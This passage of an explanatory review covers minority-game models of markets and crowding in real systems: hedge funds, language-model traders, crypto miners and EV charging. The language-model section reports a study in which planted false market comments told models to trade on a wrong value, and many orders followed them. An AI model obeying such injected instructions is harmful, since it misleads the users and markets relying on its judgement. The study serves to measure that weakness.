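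In these models the large moves come from the speculators, since with producers alone the price follows a random walk. Each speculator's score drifts at a rate equal to the strategy's average profit minus ε, and it also fluctuates with A. Because all speculators react to the same A, part of this fluctuation is common to many of them. Near the boundary the drift is weak, so the common part can move many scores above or below zero at once. Speculators then enter or leave together, which makes A and therefore the scores fluctuate more, so turbulent periods tend to persist.

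In larger markets, the common part of the fluctuation is weaker. For any fixed nonzero ε, the distribution of price changes returns to a bell curve as the market grows. The range of ε that produces large moves shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/4), so it is half as wide in a market with 16 times as many traders. With 70 speculators per history and ε = 0.01, simulated markets with the same settings had either frequent extreme moves or none. The extreme moves disappear if speculators react only weakly to their scores.

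*Stylized facts of financial markets and market crashes in Minority Games*, by Challet, Marsili and Zhang, studies a related version in which each speculator has two strategies and may choose not to trade. With 9,600 speculators, 320 producers and 32 histories, the market crashed repeatedly. After each crash, all the speculators stayed out, leaving the patterns created by producers unexploited. Speculators gradually regained confidence and came back, but their number fluctuated more and more, until so many rushed in that the price jumped and drove them out again. The jumps were as likely to be upward as downward, because the model treats buying and selling alike.

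Large moves in this version also cluster much as they do in real prices. The correlation between the sizes of price changes falls off as a power of the time between them, with an exponent of roughly 0.1 to 0.3 in real data and 0.09 to 0.6 in the model, depending on the settings. Challet and colleagues adjusted the settings to get a realistic tail exponent of 3.8, so the match shows only that the model can produce realistic results, not that it predicts them.

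All of this depends on speculators ignoring their own effect on the price. If they account for it even approximately, they stop switching, as in the ordinary game, and both the extreme moves and the clustering vanish.

Volume can also vary because traders gain and lose money. Challet and colleagues let speculators invest a fixed fraction of their wealth each round, and again found extreme moves and clustering close to the critical point. In the basic form of this model, the price eventually stops moving if alpha is below its critical value.

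### Why a market would sit near the critical point

If realistic prices appear only near a critical point, something has to keep markets there. One candidate is the entry of new traders, who use up predictability until little is left. But this explains only why a market would approach the boundary. The tail exponent changes along the boundary, and Challet and Marsili do not explain why real markets should be at the part where it is about 3. *Stylized facts in minority games with memory* argues more broadly that since markets of all kinds have such price changes, a reasonable model should produce them without careful tuning.

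Reproducing these patterns is also weak evidence for a model. *Minority Games* notes that power laws in financial data may have causes other than a critical point. Andersen and Sornette argue more broadly that many models can imitate a set of statistical features whether or not they describe the real mechanism.

### Taxing transactions

The version of the game with optional trading can be used to study the effects of a tax on speculation. In 1972 the economist James Tobin proposed a tax of 0.05 to 0.5 per cent on currency transactions, to steady exchange rates by discouraging speculation. Critics replied that speculators also provide liquidity, making it easy for others to trade without moving the price, and that driving them out could make prices less stable.

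Bianconi, Galla and Marsili, in *Effects of Tobin Taxes in Minority Game markets*, add the tax to ε, so that speculators need a higher return before they trade. Producers pay it too, but they go on trading regardless. The effect depends on how close the market is to the critical region:

- With one speculator and one producer per history, far from that region, a small tax barely changes either the swings or the predictability.
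- With 20 or 60 speculators per history and a small ε, the untaxed market has violent swings. The tax moves it away from the critical region, and the swings become much smaller.

The calmer market is less efficient because the speculators who leave no longer remove the patterns that producers create. Revenue from speculators is highest at an intermediate rate because too few of them trade at higher rates.

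A small tax also takes a long time to calm the market, because the delay is inversely proportional to the tax rate. If speculators enter and leave the market faster than that, a small tax may have no effect, while a large one can still reduce the swings.

Two features of the model favour the tax. Producers in the model cannot trade less when transactions cost more, as real companies might. The model also holds the market's liquidity constant when speculators leave, which sets aside the critics' main objection. However, Bianconi and colleagues report similar results in simulations where liquidity depends on the number of active traders. The model's tax rates cannot guide policy directly, because they are in units of the game's payoff and do not correspond to a percentage of the amount traded.

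## Crowding in real markets and automated systems

To measure crowding, researchers need to know what individual agents did, or at least which of them acted together. They rarely have this information for real markets. A price record, like the imbalance in the minority game, shows only the combined effect of everyone's choices. Most evidence of crowding in markets is therefore indirect, though lenders' records and some automated systems provide more detail about individual agents.

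### Fitting the games to prices

In *Application of multi-agent games to the prediction of financial time-series* (2001), Johnson, Lamper and colleagues used a version of the minority game to predict the hourly dollar/yen exchange rate from 1990 to 1999. The agents learned from the rate's actual rises and falls, and their combined choices served as the forecast for the next hour.

The forecasts were right about 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent on an artificial price series that moved at random. If price moves are of similar size whether the forecasts are right or wrong, a trader who followed the forecasts would gain about 8 per cent of an average hourly move per trade. Johnson and colleagues concede that trading every hour would be prohibitively expensive.

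They had a stronger result when the "market" was itself a simulated game. About half of its large moves came when a second game, fitted to the price record, gave a narrow range of forecasts pointing clearly up or down. A real market would be as predictable only if it worked like the game, and the exchange-rate test can't establish that. The test shows that the hourly data contained a pattern, which a contact at Goldman Sachs also confirmed, but other forecasting methods might have found it too.

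Wiesinger, Sornette and Satinover (2010), in *Reverse Engineering Financial Markets with Majority and Minority Games using Genetic Algorithms*, compared five payoff rules on the Nasdaq Composite share index. For each day, they searched for the set of strategies that best reproduced the index over the preceding weeks, then used that set to predict whether the index would rise or fall the next day. The table shows how often the predictions were right.

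| Agents' payoff rule | All 606 days | 202 days with a trend | 404 days without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 55% | 57% | 53% |
| Majority | 57% | 66% | 53% |
| Majority of the next round, as in the dollar game | 57% | 67% | 52% |
| Minority of the next round | 54% | 58% | 52% |
| Half the agents minority, half majority | 56% | 67% | 51% |

Over all 606 days, every rule did better than at least 98 per cent of 1,000 sets of random guesses. But most of the success came from trending periods, defined as those with at least twice as many days in one direction as in the other. Predicting that direction every day would have been right at least 67 per cent of the time, and the best games only matched this. The games had to work out the direction from recent weeks, but a person could do the same by counting rises and falls.

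In periods without a trend, none of the results was significant at the 5 per cent level. The two groups of days also overlap, since nearly two months in the spring of 1984 count as both trending and trendless.

Wiesinger and colleagues suggest that the minority games did well during trends because the trends contained small corrections. However, opposite payoff rules both fitted the index well enough to beat guessing, so a good fit does not identify the rule that real traders follow. Neither study observed traders or measured crowding, and both assumed that traders respond to a shared record of price changes.

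### The quantitative funds in August 2007

In the week of 6 August 2007, several hedge funds that chose shares by formula suffered record losses. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that one Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 per cent of its value in a week. Most of the funds were market-neutral, meaning they bought shares their formulas rated highly and bet against those rated poorly, so that movements of the whole market would cancel out.

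Khandani and Lo (2008), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that many quantitative funds held similar portfolios. They suggest that at least one large fund had to close positions quickly, perhaps to repay loans, and that its trades pushed down the shares that similar funds owned and pushed up those they had bet against. The other funds lost money and reduced their own positions, which moved prices further in the same directions.

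Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' positions, so they built portfolios from five well-known formulas. Three compared a company's share price with its book value, earnings or cash flow, and two measured how much its share price or earnings had risen. For each formula, they ranked about 1,500 American companies, bought shares in the top tenth and bet against the bottom tenth.

If funds were closing such positions, shares near the top and bottom of the rankings should have had unusually high trading volume. In early August, the rankings explained more than 10 per cent of the differences in trading volume between shares. Over the last three months of the sample, they still explained more than 5 per cent, a level they had never reached before July.

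Prices also moved as one would expect if forced selling had affected them temporarily. By the end of Friday 10 August, the five portfolios were back at about their value on Monday morning. Funds that had borrowed heavily could not benefit fully from the recovery. The book-value portfolio fell by only about 3 per cent between 1 and 7 August, but Khandani and Lo calculate that a fund holding positions in it worth eight times its capital would have lost 24 per cent. A loss that large would probably have forced the fund to sell before prices recovered.

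Khandani and Lo also simulated a strategy that buys shares that have just fallen and sells those that have just risen, as market-makers do. It made money before and after that week but lost heavily during it. They infer that market-makers withdrew from 8 August, leaving fewer traders to absorb the sales.

The unusual trading in highly ranked and poorly ranked shares was measured, but Khandani and Lo only inferred that the funds held the same positions and that one fund's forced sale set off the rest. They call their hypotheses "speculative, tentative, and based solely on indirect evidence". They once thought that insiders knew what had happened, but came to believe that even the people involved may not have known everything.

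The funds resembled a minority-game crowd because they apparently reached similar positions independently, by applying similar rules to the same public data. They also misjudged their combined effect on prices. Khandani and Lo quote an analyst, Rothman, who wrote that the funds' risk models had not allowed for quantitative managers "becoming our own asset class, creating our own contagion". Each fund needed to account for the price impact of all similar funds as well as its own.

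Borrowing makes the episode different from the minority game. A minority-game agent that loses on one side becomes more likely to choose the other, which eventually breaks up the crowd. A fund that takes losses on positions bought with borrowed money has to sell them, which adds to the price movement that caused the losses. The timing also differs, because a minority-game crowd loses as soon as it forms, whereas these funds lost when they tried to leave.

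### Language models as traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, tested whether language models trade alike. They gave seven models 64 market situations that differed in the gap between price and fair value, the recent trend, volatility and analysts' views. They averaged each model's five answers to each situation and subtracted the part that the gap explained. They then measured the correlation between the remainders for each of the 21 pairs of models.

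Pairs of more capable models were more alike. Ross and colleagues found that a pair's average capability and whether the same company had made both models together explained 48 per cent of the variation in correlation when they measured capability with scores from Chatbot Arena, where people vote on models' answers, and 58 per cent when they used MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Whether the same company had made both models was not a significant predictor, so spreading trades over several suppliers may not make them diverse.

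This matters because correlated choices do not average out. If each trader's choice has variance s² and the average correlation between two traders is ρ, the variance of the average choice of N traders is

(1 − ρ)s²/N + ρs²

The first term vanishes as the population grows, but the second stays. Ross and colleagues estimate the second term at about 0.010, compared with a variance of 0.021 for a single model, which implies a ρ of about 0.48. Volatility is 1 + (N − 1)ρ times that of independent traders, or about 49 times for 101 traders with this correlation.

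That figure is probably too high for real trades, because averaging five answers removes much of the randomness that would make models act differently. The correlated part isn't necessarily error, since two models may sensibly respond to the same analyst's view. The 21 pairs are also not independent, because they come from only seven models.

Ross and colleagues then simulated a market for one asset, whose fair value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Copies of one model traded alongside noise traders. The models saw an imprecise signal of the fair value, and the price moved with the balance of buy and sell orders. The price stayed closer to fair value when models made up a larger share of the traders. The table shows the results when all the traders were copies of one model.

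| Model | Order size per unit of gap | Average distance from fair value |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 1.51 | 1.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.25 | 1.69 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.15 | 2.10 |

Sonnet, the most capable of the three on both tests, kept the price furthest from fair value, which Ross and colleagues attribute to its smaller orders. If each order is λ times the gap between fair value and the price, and the price moves by δ times the average order, each round multiplies the gap by 1 − δλ. A larger λ closes the gap faster up to a point, but the swings grow once δλ exceeds 2, the same limit that applies to the learning rate in the game without history.

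In another test, the models received eight market comments per round. With neutral comments, the models still kept the price closer to fair value than noise traders did, although volatility rose with the models' share of the market. When all the comments claimed that the fair-value signal was 25 to 30 per cent too high, markets made up only of models strayed five to seven times as far from fair value as markets of noise traders. Every order moved the price towards fair value when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 68 per cent of orders from Gemini 2.0 Flash, 54 per cent from Haiku and 42 per cent from Sonnet did so.

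The comments also told the models to trade on the lower estimate, so the test partly measures how readily models follow planted instructions. Ross and colleagues did not run the test with people.

The false comments act as a shared signal, like the public record in the minority game. But this market has a fair value, so when the signal is accurate, traders can all be right to buy at the same time. Identical behaviour is harmful only when the shared information is wrong or the reaction is too strong. The claim that better models make markets riskier rests mainly on the correlation test. The market simulations compared only three models, and Ross and colleagues say they have yet to test the effect of population size.

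Other experiments on whether language models herd have had mixed results. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of trading agents, describes Federal Reserve experiments in which language models herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. It also describes a study in which models copied analyst ratings that appeared in their prompts. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) cites a finding that ten language-model forecasters in a prediction market were equivalent to only about 1.4 independent ones. If every pair were equally correlated, the correlation would be about 0.68.

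All this evidence comes from experiments and simulations. Economists have standard measures of herding, but none of the studies in the survey applied them to agents trading in live markets.

### Regulators' warnings and what they have observed

In April 2025 the Bank of England warned in *Financial Stability in Focus* that future AI trading strategies could lead firms to take increasingly similar positions and act alike in a crisis. That October, the Financial Stability Board, which monitors financial risks for the G20 countries, said herd-like behaviour could result if too many institutions used the same models and specialised hardware, as Reuters reported in *Global financial watchdogs to ramp up monitoring of AI* (2025). The board also listed market correlations among the risks that are hard to monitor because data is lacking, according to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial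 Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025).

In November 2026, Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, said AI trading agents could collude, amplify volatility and threaten the supply of liquidity (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). Four days later, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr warned of the risk of traders relying on a few models trained on overlapping data, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs*.

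The Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026) reports little evidence that firms were using advanced AI in core trading and investment. One reason was that firms thought such systems too unpredictable to be worth the risk. The committee expected the danger from AI in trading to grow, possibly quickly, and warned that firms' incentives to deploy AI agents might not reflect the cost to others of sharper market movements. In *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (Breeden, 2026), the Bank's deputy governor told Parliament that the Bank was using simulations to study when AI traders might herd.

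The same committee record describes an actual case of crowding, among hedge funds trading British government bonds. After war broke out between Iran and the US and Israel, some of these funds sold out of positions that many of them held. Their net borrowing against the bonds fell by 21 per cent, or £19 billion. The yield on two-year British bonds, which rises when their price falls, went up by one percentage point, compared with 0.61 points in the US and 0.72 in Germany. The committee judged that the funds' selling had amplified the rise.

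The fall in borrowing was measured, whereas Khandani and Lo had to infer that funds held similar portfolios in 2007. As in 2007, the trigger came from outside, and the funds had been pursuing similar strategies with borrowed money. The market kept working throughout. The committee did not estimate how much the selling moved prices, and its record does not attribute the selling to AI.

### Miners switching between two currencies

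Cryptocurrency miners earn new coins by solving computational puzzles. The network adjusts the difficulty of the puzzles so that some miner adds a block of transactions, and earns a reward, about every ten minutes. When more computing power is used to mine one currency, its puzzles eventually get harder and each miner earns less, so choosing which currency to mine is an anti-coordination game with a delayed penalty for crowding.

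Bitcoin Cash split from Bitcoin in 2017, and miners could switch freely between the two. *Bitcoin vs. Bitcoin Cash* (2019) explains that Bitcoin Cash at first adjusted its mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks (about two weeks), as Bitcoin does. If nine tenths of the computing power left just after an adjustment, blocks would take 100 minutes each and the next adjustment would be 20 weeks away. Bitcoin Cash therefore had an emergency rule that lowered the difficulty sooner. But the lower difficulty attracted miners, and with ten times the usual computing power, 2,016 blocks would take about 1.4 days. The difficulty then rose, and these "fickle" miners returned to Bitcoin.

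On 13 November 2017, Bitcoin Cash began adjusting its difficulty after every block, based on the previous 144 blocks (about a day's worth), according to *Using Economic Risk to Model Miner Hash Rate Allocation in Cryptocurrencies* (2018). In *Unstable Throughput* (2020), Ilie, Werner and colleagues found from Bitcoin Cash's records that its difficulty rule still created a feedback loop that made block times rise and fall in cycles. In their simulations, a rule that gave older blocks steadily less weight removed the severe swings.

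The cycles in block times have been measured, and like crowds in the minority game, they involve many agents reacting quickly to the same public signal. But the miners who switched collected coins that were easy to mine before the difficulty rose, so crowding did not hurt them. The currency's users had to put up with transactions being processed irregularly.

### Cars that charge at the same cheap hour

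Many electricity suppliers charge less at night, and drivers of electric cars can set a timer to start charging when the cheap period begins. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* (2026) reviews simulations of part of the South Australian grid with 56 local transformers. A fleet of 1,000 cars that started charging together at around 1 a.m. would need 3,688 kW at its peak, compared with 871 kW if the cars started charging on arrival under a flat price. If all cars were electric and every driver used the cheap period, charging would overload 34 of the 56 transformers, compared with 5 under the flat price.

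Real charging records show the same kind of peak. *Large-Scale Scenarios of Electric Vehicle Charging with a Data-Driven Model of Control* (2021) reports spikes at 11 p.m. and midnight, which it attributes to night-time prices. Its projections for 2030 include a spike of around 3 GW when the cheap period starts.

The simulated peaks depend on how many drivers set timers. In Australian records from *Driving and charging an EV in Australia* (2022), the midnight peak was smaller than the noon peak, which averaged 368 W per car on weekdays and 423 W at weekends. The simulated fleet needed nearly 3,700 W per car, but the figures are not directly comparable because averaging over many days smooths out the highest peaks. *Achieving Reliable Coordination of Residential Plug-in Electric Vehicle Charging* (2021) took charging sessions from an American trial and moved their start to midnight wherever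 the driver's schedule allowed. On several days of one week, the resulting peak was well above that of unmanaged charging.

The spikes in charging at cheap hours have been measured, but the transformer overloads come from simulations. The timers all respond to the same signal in the same way, but the drivers aren't playing an anti-coordination game, because the night price stays the same however many cars are charging. No driver has a reason to choose another hour, so learning from experience would not spread them out.

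Staggering the times at which electric cars start charging can lower peak electricity demand. In projections for 2030, the peak was lower when 40 per cent of drivers with home chargers set timers, with start times spread evenly from 8 p.m. to 3 a.m., than when no one used timers. *Smart charging without rebound peaks* concludes that prices can also limit the peaks if they respond to demand, which would give each driver a reason to avoid the hours that others choose.
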